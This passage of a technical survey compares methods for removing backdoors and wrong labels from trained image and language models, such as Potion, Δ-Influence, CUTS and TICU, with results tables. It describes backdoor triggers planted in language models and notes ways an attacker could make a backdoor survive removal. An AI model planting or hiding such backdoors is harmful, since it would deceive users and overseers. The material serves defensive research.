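To test this, they plotted a histogram of the ratios $r_i$ for each kind of bad data. The backdoor produced a few extreme values, as high as about 800, while class confusion produced none above 200. This fits their explanation, but the comparison may not be quite fair, because the CIFAR-10 confusion test had ten times as many bad images as the backdoor test. Bad images that the developer hasn't found add to the denominator, as do those in the forget set when the denominator covers all the training data, so having more bad images can by itself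 lower the ratios. But this can't fully explain SSD's failure, because SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where both tests had 500 bad images.

Schoepf and colleagues provide further evidence with Potion, which builds on SSD and changes more and more weights until the model's accuracy on the forget set falls below a limit. Potion did very well against the backdoor but badly damaged the model when used against class confusion and random wrong labels. The damage would make sense if the effect of those labels is spread so widely that removing it means changing much of the network.

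Goel and colleagues (2022) give another reason. Suppose an image dataset has two classes, and half the images in each are labelled as the other. A neural network can memorise all the labels, but it will classify only about half of new images correctly. Retraining on the correctly labelled half would give a much better classifier. To match it, an unlearning method has to teach the model something it didn't know.

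SSD can't do that because it only shrinks weights. After the backdoor attack, the classifier can still recognize a truck, and it gives the right answer once the white pixels stop affecting its output. A classifier trained on swapped labels may never have learned to tell cats from dogs reliably, so SSD may have no correct behavior to restore. Both explanations could be true, and the histogram doesn't show which matters more.

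Neither test involved an attacker who knew about SSD. Goel and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker might, for example, spread a trigger's effect over many weights, which would make the backdoor look more like class confusion.

### A medical test with two classes

Goel and colleagues repeated the backdoor test on PCam, a set of lymph node tissue scans in which the classifier has to detect cancer that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Retraining, further training and the bad teacher again did poorly until the developer had found most of the poison, and SSD again worked at low values of α. This time SCRUB also did well when the developer had found much less of the poison.

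The researchers had expected this result because there are only two classes. SCRUB pushes the model away from its original answers on the forget set. If a poisoned scan makes the model answer "no cancer", the only other possible answer is "cancer", which is correct. On CIFAR-10, a model that moves away from class zero could settle on any of nine other classes, and eight of them would be wrong. SCRUB's success on the scans is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with more classes, and a company should be careful about generalising from any test with a yes-or-no answer.

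### Choosing settings without the true labels

SSD's results depend heavily on its threshold and its shrinking constant. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of the two, using ten thresholds and five constants, and tried eight settings for SCRUB. A researcher who knows the true labels could choose the setting with the highest corrected accuracy, but a company often knows only that the labels in the forget set are wrong, not what they should be.

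Overall accuracy on a separate validation set is a poor measure of whether the backdoor is gone, because a classifier can keep the backdoor and still score very well if few of the validation pictures have white pixels. Goel and colleagues instead use the simple average of accuracy on the validation set and the share of the forget set for which the model's prediction has changed.

Suppose one setting gives 90% accuracy and changes 20% of the answers, while another gives 80% accuracy and changes 95%. Their scores are 55% and 87.5%, so the company would choose the second. Under this rule, it would give up one percentage point of accuracy for any gain of more than one point in changed answers. This may partly explain SSD's large accuracy loss. Goel and colleagues looked at all the settings for α = 0.5 and found a few that combined high accuracy with successful unlearning. A rule that gave more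 weight to accuracy might have chosen one of those.

The rule also counts any change of answer as a success, even if the new answer is wrong. A model that calls every poisoned truck a frog gets a perfect score on the forget set. Having someone label the 50 photographs correctly would fix this at little expense, at least for pictures that people can easily recognise. The company could then measure accuracy directly. It should keep some of the photographs out of the forget set, though, because a method may correct the ones in the set without correcting others like them.

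### Can the company find the rest?

If a company could use the 50 photographs to find the other 450, it could retrain without any of them. According to Goel and colleagues, whether it can find them depends on how many bad samples it has already found, how many numbers describe each sample, and how complicated a rule is needed to separate bad samples from good ones. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so even 500 known bad images are few by comparison.

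Learning theory makes this more precise. The complexity of a family of rules, $d$, is the largest number of samples that the family can divide into good and bad in every possible way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites the standard result that, for the hardest rule in the family, any method that is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, with probability $1-\delta$, needs a number of labelled samples of order

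$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For rules that draw a straight boundary through the 3,072 numbers, $d$ is 3,073. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is on the order of 300,000 samples, six times the size of CIFAR-10. But this is the worst case, and a rule that checks whether three particular pixels are white is so much simpler that a few examples would be enough to find it. Finding the rest of the bad data is therefore feasible for Goel and colleagues' own backdoor.

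More encouragingly, Kaneko also proves that if an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned samples, the training process must have learned to recognise the trigger. A developer with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and use the new model as a detector. In Goel and colleagues' test, about 100 poisoned images seem to have been enough to teach the backdoor. A company that had found 100 of the 500 (an α of 0.2), along with plenty of good photographs from the same inspection, might then have enough to train a detector.

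If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the 49,500 good photographs, the company would lose 495 of them, which is probably worth it to remove the poison. A more serious limitation is that Kaneko's result requires representative examples of the trigger, which an attacker can make hard to obtain. For example, a detector trained only on photographs with the white pixels would not have learned to recognize the faint pattern.

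The problem is harder when there are no confirmed examples of bad data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the developer makes some assumption about the data. White pixels that always go with class zero look statistically much like stripes that always go with zebras. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, filtering out backdoor samples is nearly equivalent to training a model that resists the trigger, so in those cases a company can't expect filtering to be much easier.

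After SSD removed the backdoor, the model also classified the poisoned training images correctly, including those the developer hadn't found. A company could therefore check by hand the photographs whose labels differ from the corrected model's predictions, then retrain without the bad ones. A model that has lost nine points of accuracy would also misclassify many correctly labelled photographs, so staff would have a long list to check, but probably a much shorter one than the 40,000 photographs they would have to inspect at random to reach an α of 0.8.

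## Methods that work from a partial sample of the bad data

A company that has found 50 of its 500 poisoned photographs can't clean its dataset by removing only those. SSD, the damping method that worked against the backdoor at low α, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost nine points. Researchers have since tried several ways to use the known bad samples to address the effects of the unknown ones. Some methods use the 50 photographs to locate the weights responsible for the fault, assuming that the other 450 act through the same weights. Another traces a wrong prediction back to the training data. A company that understands the attack well enough to imitate it can also make new bad samples and see how the model responds.

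### Damping weights more carefully

Potion, by Schoepf and Foster, shrinks weights according to the same importance ratio as SSD, but measures importance and selects settings differently.

The first change deals with outliers. Suppose a weight has a true importance of 0.002 to the forget set and 0.001 to the training data, a ratio of 2. If a poor estimate puts its importance to the training data at 0.00001, the ratio becomes 200. With a threshold of 50, SSD would shrink a weight that the model needs for ordinary pictures. Schoepf and Foster suspect that most of SSD's accuracy loss comes from mistakes like this.

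Better estimates would take far more computation, so Potion tries to make extreme values rarer. It builds on a version of SSD that doesn't need labels and measures how strongly each weight affects the squared length of the model's output vector $f$. Calculus shows what the squaring does:

$$\frac{\partial \lVert f\rVert^2}{\partial w} = 2\lVert f\rVert\,\frac{\partial \lVert f\rVert}{\partial w}.$$

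If two pictures produce outputs of length 2 and 20, and a model weight affects both lengths equally, squaring the lengths makes the second picture count ten times as much as the first. Potion uses the plain length, so the two pictures count equally. In a small test with random outputs, raising the length to the power 0.5 or 3 also gave more extreme values than using the plain length.

The second change is a stopping rule that uses only the known poisoned samples. Before unlearning, the model puts all 50 photographs in class zero, matching their false labels. Potion lowers its threshold in small steps, changing more of the network each time. It stops when the model's agreement with the false labels has fallen to 20% of its original level, or 10 photographs in this case.

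Unlearning should not change the model's answer on all 50 photographs, because about 5 of them really do belong in class zero and changing those answers would require damaging the model. The rule that Goel and colleagues used for SSD favors this damage because it counts every changed answer as a success. Accuracy on the retain set is also a poor guide, since it falls when unlearning works and the model stops giving the 450 missed photographs their false labels.

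Schoepf and Foster repeated the backdoor test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images and α from 0.1 to 1. The table gives averages over all these cases. "Poison healed" is accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy that retraining achieves after all the poison is removed.

| Method | Poison healed | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2% | 0 |
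| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | None |
| SSD, best of 50 settings | 83.4% | 5.68 |
| SSD with the stopping rule | 87.5% | 3.76 |
| Stopping rule and squared output length | 92.5% | 2.62 |
| Potion (stopping rule and plain length) | 93.7% | 1.41 |

Each change helps. According to the paper's text, the stopping rule alone cuts the damage to 46% of SSD's, but the table shows 66% (3.76 out of 5.68). The 46% figure comes from the next row, where the method also uses the label-free measure of importance.

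Potion is also fast, taking 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 141 for retraining. But even with all the poison identified, it healed only 94.5%, while retraining healed nearly everything, so a company with a complete list of the poisoned data should still retrain if that is practical.

The hardest version of the test supplies only one poisoned image. SSD had no effect in this setting, while Potion healed 68% of the poison on average, with large differences between cases. Doubling the search variable at every step, instead of raising it by 10%, increased the average to 81%. The larger steps overshoot the 20% stopping point, which suggests that this stopping point is rather cautious when only one image is available.

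Schoepf and Foster also tested Potion, with its settings unchanged, against other triggers on a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network. One trigger was a patch in a random corner of each picture, and another was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. They used the datasets Imagenette (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes).

| Trigger and dataset | Before | Retraining without the known poison | Potion |
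|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, Imagenette | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% |
| Moving patch, Imagenette | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Wave pattern, Imagenette | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed patch, ImageNet | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% |
| Moving patch, ImageNet | 53.8% | 70.6% | 96.9% |
| Wave pattern, ImageNet | 43.9% | 65.1% | 68.0% |

The moving patch looks easy to remove partly because the attack was weak, but a single image was never enough to remove it. The wave pattern is harder to remove, and on ImageNet, Potion did only three points better than retraining. Schoepf and Foster think a pattern mixed into the whole picture is harder to separate from ordinary features than a patch.

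They deliberately left out mislabelled samples. They argue that wrong labels with no trigger have nothing in common, so removing the effect of one does little to remove the effects of the others. In the tests of Redirection for Erasing Memory, described in the previous section, Potion badly damaged the model when the labels were wrong, which supports that choice.

### Resetting weights, or adding new ones

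RELOAD, by Newatia and colleagues, was designed for privacy requests, so that a company can delete someone's photographs at once and unlearn them later. It needs the retain set and one thing saved from the original training, the gradient of the loss on all the data. Because the total loss is a sum over samples, subtraction recovers the gradient of the deleted ones:

$$g_{\text{forget}} = g_{\text{all}} - g_{\text{retain}}.$$

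The method then works as follows:

1. Take one step of gradient ascent along $g_{\text{forget}}$.
2. Give each weight a score, $|g_{\text{forget}}|/|g_{\text{all}}|$, with a small constant added to the top and bottom.
3. Reset the weights with the lowest scores to fresh random values.
4. Train on the retain set until the model recovers.

The third step may seem backwards, because SSD targets the weights with the highest ratios. Newatia and colleagues argue that a weight with a small gradient on the forget set is already well fitted to those samples, so it must carry knowledge of them. But a weight unrelated to the forget set also has a small gradient on it, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The reset does seem to matter in practice. When Newatia and colleagues removed the digit 8 from a house-number classifier, the model still gave 8 as its most likely answer after the ascent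 step and stopped only after the reset.

For correction, not needing the forget set is little advantage, because the company has to know which samples are bad to leave them out of the retain set. RELOAD's success against a backdoor at an α of 0.1 is more interesting, because its last step trains on the 90 of 100 poisoned images that nobody had identified. It isn't clear why those 90 don't bring the backdoor back. Newatia and colleagues report success in every kind of correction they tried with less than 80% of the bad data identified. However, the "bad teacher" method did better on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, though it used much more computation.

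Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), the 2025 method of Schoepf and colleagues, instead adds new neurons to the network at unlearning time, redirects the corrupted data to them, and then discards them or switches them off. This is meant to confine the wrong answers to a part of the network that nothing else needs. Schoepf and colleagues designed REM for cases from random wrong labels to regular triggers, and from low α to high. They report that it does well across that range, while earlier methods fail outside the part they were made for.

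### Tracing a wrong prediction back to its causes

A company may learn of an attack before it has found any poisoned training samples, for example when a customer complains that the classifier called a truck a dog. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such wrong prediction, looks for the training samples that caused it, and then removes them, usually by retraining the model without them.

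It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to a prediction. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means support for the prediction, the score is

$$I = \nabla L(\text{test})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\text{train}),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian from the Newton step. Two samples have a high score if learning from one would also have taught the model the other.

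Ranking the training data by this score works badly. Suppose the affected picture is a truck with white pixels that the model puts in class zero. The poisoned photographs support that answer, but so do many honest pictures of class-zero objects. Δ-Influence therefore looks at how the score changes:

1. Give the affected picture a random different label, and blur, rotate or recolour it.
2. Recalculate the influence of every training sample on the altered picture, and subtract the original score.
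3. Repeat with other alterations.
4. Flag a sample if its score falls sharply in nearly all the repetitions.

The alterations break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the scores of poisoned samples fall almost every time. A clean sample's score may fall once or twice, but rarely that consistently. Changing only the label found 97.5% of the patch-backdoor images in CIFAR-10, but just 4% of the flagged images were poisoned. Changing only the picture missed almost a third of the poisoned images. Changing both found 99.1%, and 17.6% of the flagged images were poisoned.

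Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 under three attacks: a patch in the corner, an invisible pattern over the whole image, and Witches' Brew, the targeted attack with correct labels. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other numbers.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Share found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% | About 2,300 |
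| Invisible pattern, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% | 13.3% | About 3,300 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% | About 2,800 |
| Patch, CIFAR-100 | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% | About 600 |
| Invisible pattern, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 100% | 2.9% | About 4,200 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% | About 3,600 |

When models were retrained without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. The best of five other detection methods achieved this in three cases.

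On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only about 97 of the 500 images poisoned by Witches' Brew, yet removing them took the attack's success from 100% to 0%. When Li and colleagues removed the other 403 instead, the attack still succeeded every time. The attack evidently depended almost entirely on a few images, so α can be a misleading measure for it. Depending on which images it had found, a company could be safe with an α of 0.2 or still as vulnerable as before with an α of 0.8. The invisible pattern, by contrast, survives unless nearly all of its images are removed, which is why Li and colleagues want researchers to use it as a test.

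A company that has 50 poisoned training photographs could start the search from one of them instead of from a wrong prediction. Against the Witches' Brew attack, this worked on CIFAR-100 but failed on CIFAR-10, where the method found 8.4% of the poisoned samples and the attack still succeeded every time. Li and colleagues explain that poisoned samples affect one another only weakly, while the wrong prediction reflects their combined effect. If the attack uses a visible patch of white pixels, the company can easily avoid the problem by pasting the patch onto a test picture to produce a wrong prediction itself.

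Using more wrong predictions also helps. On Imagenette with the patch, using five affected images instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were actually poisoned from 49% to 67%. With the invisible pattern, the share rose only from 26% to 28%.

The method needs all the training data, and someone has to choose how sharp a fall must be to count and how many exceptions to allow. Li and colleagues tuned these settings to balance missed poison against false alarms. This tuning seems to require some samples already known to be good or bad, which a company that has received one complaint may not have.

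### Clean samples wrongly flagged

Even a good detector can put many clean samples in the forget set. In the CIFAR-10 patch test, Δ-Influence, the most precise method compared, flagged about 2,800 images, of which 496 were poisoned. Ordinary influence scores flagged about 12,000, almost a quarter of the dataset, and still missed a third of the poisoned images.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with the flagged images. Li and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on the same flagged sets. Retraining and further training on the retain set removed the poison and kept accuracy high. SCRUB and SSD also removed the poison but greatly reduced accuracy, and the bad teacher method failed to remove it.

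The difference makes sense because a method that trains only on the retain set loses little when clean photographs are wrongly put in the forget set. Here it loses 2,300 of them, less than 5% of the data. With Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, retraining without the flagged images gave an accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 92.2% when only poisoned images were removed. SCRUB and SSD, however, actively work against whatever is in the forget set, so if most of it consists of correctly labelled cats and trucks, they make the model worse at classifying cats and trucks.

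Further training did well here, although Pawelczyk and colleagues found it nearly useless against Witches' Brew. The results may differ because of the amount of training. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed at most a tenth of the computation used for the original training. Li and colleagues followed the training procedure of Goel and colleagues, who found that further training took about a fifth as long as retraining.

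False positives should be especially awkward for Potion's stopping rule. Let $q$ be the share of clean samples in the forget set. After a perfect repair, the model still agrees with the labels of all the clean samples and with about a tenth of the poisoned ones, so agreement is

$$q + 0.1\,(1-q).$$

For this to reach 20%, $q$ can be at most about 11%. In the flagged set from the CIFAR-10 patch test, $q$ is about 82%, so Potion would remove the backdoor and then keep damaging the model until it also misclassified most of the clean images. A company could estimate $q$ by checking a few dozen flagged images and raise the stopping point to match, but with so many clean images the importance scores would also be less reliable.

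### Imitating the corruption

Sometimes the training data no longer exist, or a company has bought a model and never had them. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, correct a model without any of its training samples, provided the company knows what kind of corruption to look for. Their method, CUTS, has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of new pictures and corrupt them in the suspected way, for example by adding the white pixels and the label "class zero".
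2. Train the model on this set for a short time, which makes the fault worse.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the direction in which the fault grows.
4. Move the original weights the opposite way.

If $w$ is the original model and $w_{\text{bad}}$ the worsened one, the corrected weights are

$$w - s\,(w_{\text{bad}} - w).$$

This approach, called task arithmetic, treats the clean data and the corruption as two separate tasks, each of which has added its own vector to the weights. If the extra training moves a weight from 3 to 3.5, subtracting $s = 2$ times that change from the original weight gives a corrected weight of 2.

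The company also has to choose $s$ without clean data. For a backdoor, CUTS takes the smallest $s$ at which no more than 1% of the corrupted pictures still get the attacker's label. Wrong labels leave no such signal, so CUTS checks whether pictures that are close together in the model's internal representations get the same answer. It penalizes a model that uses too few classes, because a model that gave every picture the same answer would otherwise score perfectly.

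In most tests, the new set was 2% of the original data, held back before training. Mozafari and colleagues also applied Potion to the same corrupted images for comparison. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after each method had reduced the attack's success rate below 2%.

| Model and method | 2% of data poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, before correction | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
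| DINOv3, Potion | 98.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| DINOv3, CUTS | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-18, before correction | 90.3% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-18, Potion | 85.9% | 84.8% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-18, CUTS | 69.2% | 62.2% | 73.1% |

CUTS works very well on DINOv3, a large network already trained on many other images, but loses a lot of accuracy on this ResNet-18, which started from random weights. Mozafari and colleagues report that CUTS beats Potion on average for every kind of model, but for ResNet-18 that average depends on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Potion kept more accuracy in all six cases.

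The comparison may also put Potion at a disadvantage. Mozafari and colleagues ran it until the attack succeeded on less than 1% of the corrupted pictures, whereas Schoepf and Foster recommend stopping at 20%. Still, Potion's accuracy on heavily poisoned models fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

Pretraining matters just as much for wrong labels. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels replaced at random, CUTS raised the DINOv3 model's accuracy from 81.3% to 95.4%; training without the bad labels would have given 98.8%. Over five such tests, it recovered an average of 74% of the lost accuracy, compared with 27% for models that started from random weights. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that pretraining separates the directions of different tasks, so that subtracting one disturbs the others less.

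The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a real dataset of clothing photographs with many wrong labels. Nobody knows the exact pattern of the errors, so Mozafari and colleagues roughly imitated them by giving 1,000 pictures random labels. CUTS improved accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, but training on the same pictures with correct labels reached 71.6%. When the labels are at fault, a company that can afford to label 1,000 pictures correctly should probably train on those instead.

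After training on correct labels, though, backdoor attacks still succeeded almost every time. Mozafari and colleagues found that this training moved the model in a direction nearly at right angles to the one in which the backdoor grows. This fits Pawelczyk and colleagues' explanation of why some poison survives further training, and the evidence here comes from deep networks, not just artificial data.

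The main weakness is that the company must know the type of corruption in advance. In the backdoor tests, the new pictures carried exactly the attacker's trigger and label. Mozafari and colleagues assume that monitoring or deliberate testing will reveal the type of fault. That seems reasonable for white pixels but less so for an invisible pattern.

### Removing a known trigger from a language model

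Gradient ascent on the poisoned texts, an obvious remedy when a company knows the trigger, can leave the trigger working with a new target. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) use the gradient of the loss to explain why.

Suppose a model classifies news articles, and the trigger makes it give a sports report a 90% probability of being business news, 8% world news and 2% sport. A small step of gradient ascent on the scores lowers the business score in proportion to 0.10 and raises the world news and sport scores in proportion to 0.08 and 0.02. The world news score therefore rises four times as fast as the correct one, so the original attack can fail without any gain in corrected accuracy.

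Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to ignore the trigger. Their method, TICU, takes a clean text, makes a copy with the trigger inserted, and minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') + \mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)\big] + \lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h,h')\big] + \lambda_3\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean texts. The second pulls together the predicted probabilities for the clean text, $p$, and for its copy, $p'$. The third does the same for the internal representations, $h$ and $h'$, and the last keeps the weights close to their original values, $w_0$. If the divergence from $p$ to $p'$ is at most 0.02, then by a standard inequality the trigger can't change any class's probability by more than 10 percentage points. This limit holds for the texts and triggers used in training, but Chapagain and colleagues note that it isn't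 guaranteed for every possible trigger.

They tested TICU on film reviews, hate speech and news topics, with models from the 66-million-weight DistilBERT to three language models of about 7 billion weights. On texts with the trigger, they report higher accuracy than existing methods and less shifting to other classes. The method requires a clean labelled dataset and a trigger that the company knows or can reconstruct.

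### Backdoors that nobody has found

The model may have other backdoors that the company knows nothing about. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can weaken others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

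Training the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text removed a backdoor when the trigger was inserted into 1% of the texts, or roughly 200 examples. These texts continued normally after the trigger, so the model learned to ignore it. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger left all the backdoors working, so the model wasn't simply forgetting them.

In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing "Bob" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The two fixed sentences persisted most, still appearing nearly every time after Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other kinds. In the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model, whose developers built in the language backdoors during the original training, removing one language backdoor also removed the other.

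To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations (internal signals) in every component of the network when the input contained a particular trigger. If $d_i$ is the average change in component $i$ after removing the French backdoor itself, and $d'_i$ the change after removing a different one, the distance between the two removals is

$$\sum_i |d_i - d'_i|.$$

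When this distance was small, the French backdoor usually no longer worked. Across all the backdoors, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Qwen and Llama models, and 0.72 for the larger Gaperon model. Attack success stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped quickly.

The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that similar changes cause the backdoor to disappear. Two models that have stopped responding to a trigger tend to process it in similar ways, whatever method removed the backdoor. A company also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires a reference model with that backdoor already removed.

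Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant their own backdoors and later remove them, hoping this also removes an attacker's. They caution that all eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any three strange words in a row, and a trigger of a different length or kind might survive. They also warn that an attacker who has read the paper could design a backdoor whose activation changes lie far from those of the usual removals, so that vaccination would miss it. This second risk is probably a practical one, since even the fixed sentences survived most removals without being designed to.

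### Comparing the methods

In the table, "training data" means samples from the original training set. An empty cell means none of the work described here tested that point.

| Method | Needs training data | Needs a clean set | Handles label errors | Handles backdoors | Tolerates false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | Yes | No | No, damages the model | Yes, but less well with wave patterns | |
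| RELOAD | Yes, and a saved gradient | No | Claimed | Yes, in a test with 100 poisoned images | |
| REM | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Δ-Influence with retraining | Yes, all of it | No | | Yes, and targeted poison | Yes |
| CUTS | No | No | Partly, best on pretrained models | Yes, if the trigger is known | |
| TICU | No | Yes | | Yes, if the trigger is known or reconstructed | |
| Removing one known backdoor to weaken others | No | Yes, ordinary text | | Some unknown ones | |

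## Mislabelled training samples

Ordinary label noise involves no attacker and no hidden trigger. If an annotator labels a cat as a truck, the error mainly affects the model's answers for that picture and similar ones, whereas a backdoor's white pixels can change the answer for any picture. A person could usually supply the cat's correct label in a few seconds, so a company can correct the data instead of deleting it. But there is often far more bad data. *ACD-U* (Fukunaga, Yoshida and Muneyasu, 2026) cites noise rates between 8% and 35.8% for datasets built from crowdsourced labels or web searches, while Goel and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data in their main backdoor test.

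Researchers usually simulate four kinds of noise. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any other class at random. Asymmetric noise replaces it with a similar class, such as "automobile" for a truck. The class-confusion test and the label-flipping attack in MUBox are similar to asymmetric noise. Instance-dependent noise also depends on the picture, so a blurred photo of a cat may be more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one. In open-set noise, the picture belongs to none of the classes and so has no correct label to recover, like a maple tree in a dataset with labels only for animals and vehicles.

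### How a network comes to fit wrong labels

Fukunaga and colleagues describe a well-known pattern in which networks learn from correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. This may be because the correct label can still be the most common one for similar images, even when most labels are wrong. With 80% symmetric noise and ten classes, for example, 20% of cat pictures are still labelled "cat", while each of the other nine labels appears on only about 9% of them.

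Wrong labels gain influence as training goes on. With the usual loss, each picture raises the score of its labelled class in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that class. Suppose the model gives a typical picture of a cat a 95% probability of being a cat and 0.5% of being a truck. Then $1-p$ is 0.05 if the picture is labelled correctly and 0.995 if it is labelled "truck", about 20 times as much. With enough training, the network fits the wrong labels too. In *SAP*, Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2024) flipped 10% of the labels in a toy dataset of two spirals, which made the boundary between the classes rougher and reduced test accuracy by 4.8%.

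Many filters use the loss to find wrong labels, because early in training a low loss usually means the label is correct. The filters' mistakes tend to be permanent. If a filter accepts a wrong label, the network trains on it, the loss for that label falls, and the label looks even more trustworthy at the next check.

Fukunaga and colleagues use unlearning to correct such mistakes during training. Their method periodically collects pictures whose loss is very low or has fallen sharply. It ignores those whose label matches the prediction of CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text, and trains the network away from its earlier predictions on the rest. Kodge and colleagues, by contrast, treat the 1,000 pictures with the lowest loss as the most reliable. In a fully trained network, a low loss can mean either a correct label or a memorised wrong one, so an independent check such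 as CLIP helps.

Pushing the network away from a wrong label reveals the right one only if there are two classes, as in SCRUB's test on the medical scans. With ten equally likely classes, ruling one out supplies $\log_2(10/9)$, or 0.15 bits, of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the right class, or less than 5%. *Revisiting Learning with Noisy Labels* combines gradient ascent with complementary labels, which have the same limitation because they name a class that a picture does not belong to. The rest of the information has to come from correctly labelled pictures, another model or a person.

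### When the filter makes mistakes

Suppose 10,000 of a company's 50,000 pictures have wrong labels. A filter with 90% recall finds 9,000 of them, so α is 0.9. If its precision is also 90%, it flags 10,000 pictures, and 1,000 of those have correct labels. The 40,000 pictures it doesn't flag still include 1,000 with wrong labels.

The company now has several options, which leave it with different numbers of wrong labels to train on.

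| Option | Pictures used | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 50,000 | 10,000 (20%) |
| Retrain or fine-tune without the flagged pictures | 40,000 | 1,000 (2.5%) |
| Give the flagged pictures random labels | 50,000 | About 10,000 (20%) |
| Relabel them with a model that is right 90% of the time | 50,000 | About 2,000 (4%) |
| Relabel them by hand with 98% accuracy | 50,000 | About 1,200 (2.4%) |

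Random relabelling, a common unlearning method, replaces the errors the network memorised with different ones. A few epochs of training on the new labels are probably enough to disrupt the old associations without the network memorising the new ones. The method doesn't make the labels more accurate overall. A random label is right one time in ten, so 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged pictures end up with correct labels, the same number as before.

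Relabelling keeps all 50,000 pictures, but the new labels have to be right 97.5% of the time to match the 2.5% error rate of deletion. A model is unlikely to reach that accuracy on flagged pictures, especially if it has already memorised their wrong labels.

The 1,000 false alarms are also unlikely to be typical pictures, because mislabelled samples are difficult to distinguish from samples that are hard to learn, as Kodge and colleagues point out. On average, each class loses 2.5% of its correctly labelled pictures. If half of the false alarms were unusual cats, the cat class would lose 500 of its 4,000, or 12.5%, and the cleaning would itself become a biased deletion. As in the tests of Δ-Influence, false alarms would do the most harm with methods that work against the forget set.

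### Five methods compared

*Forget or Fine-tune?*, published in August 2026, compares five ways of correcting a trained model once someone has identified the wrong labels. It tests them with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101N. Food-101N contains 310,009 food pictures in 101 classes, and an estimated 20% of its labels are wrong. The original training took 200 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 100 on Food-101N, while each correction took ten epochs.

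NegGrad performs gradient ascent on the forget set, and fine-tuning continues training on the retain set. Random relabelling gives the forget set random labels and then trains on both sets, while SalUn limits the forgetting to the weights that matter most to the forget set. According to *MUNBa Machine Unlearning via Nash Bargaining* (2025), forgetting and preserving what the model knows often require conflicting changes to the weights. MUNBa computes an update intended to serve both.

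The table gives test accuracy for the three methods with the most complete results. The CIFAR figures are averages of three runs, while the Food-101N figures come from a single run.

| Data and noise | Fine-tuning | Random relabelling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 87.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
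| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 50% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 36.5% | 32.1% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 30% | 61.4% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 50% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 63.4% |
| Food-101N | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.9% |

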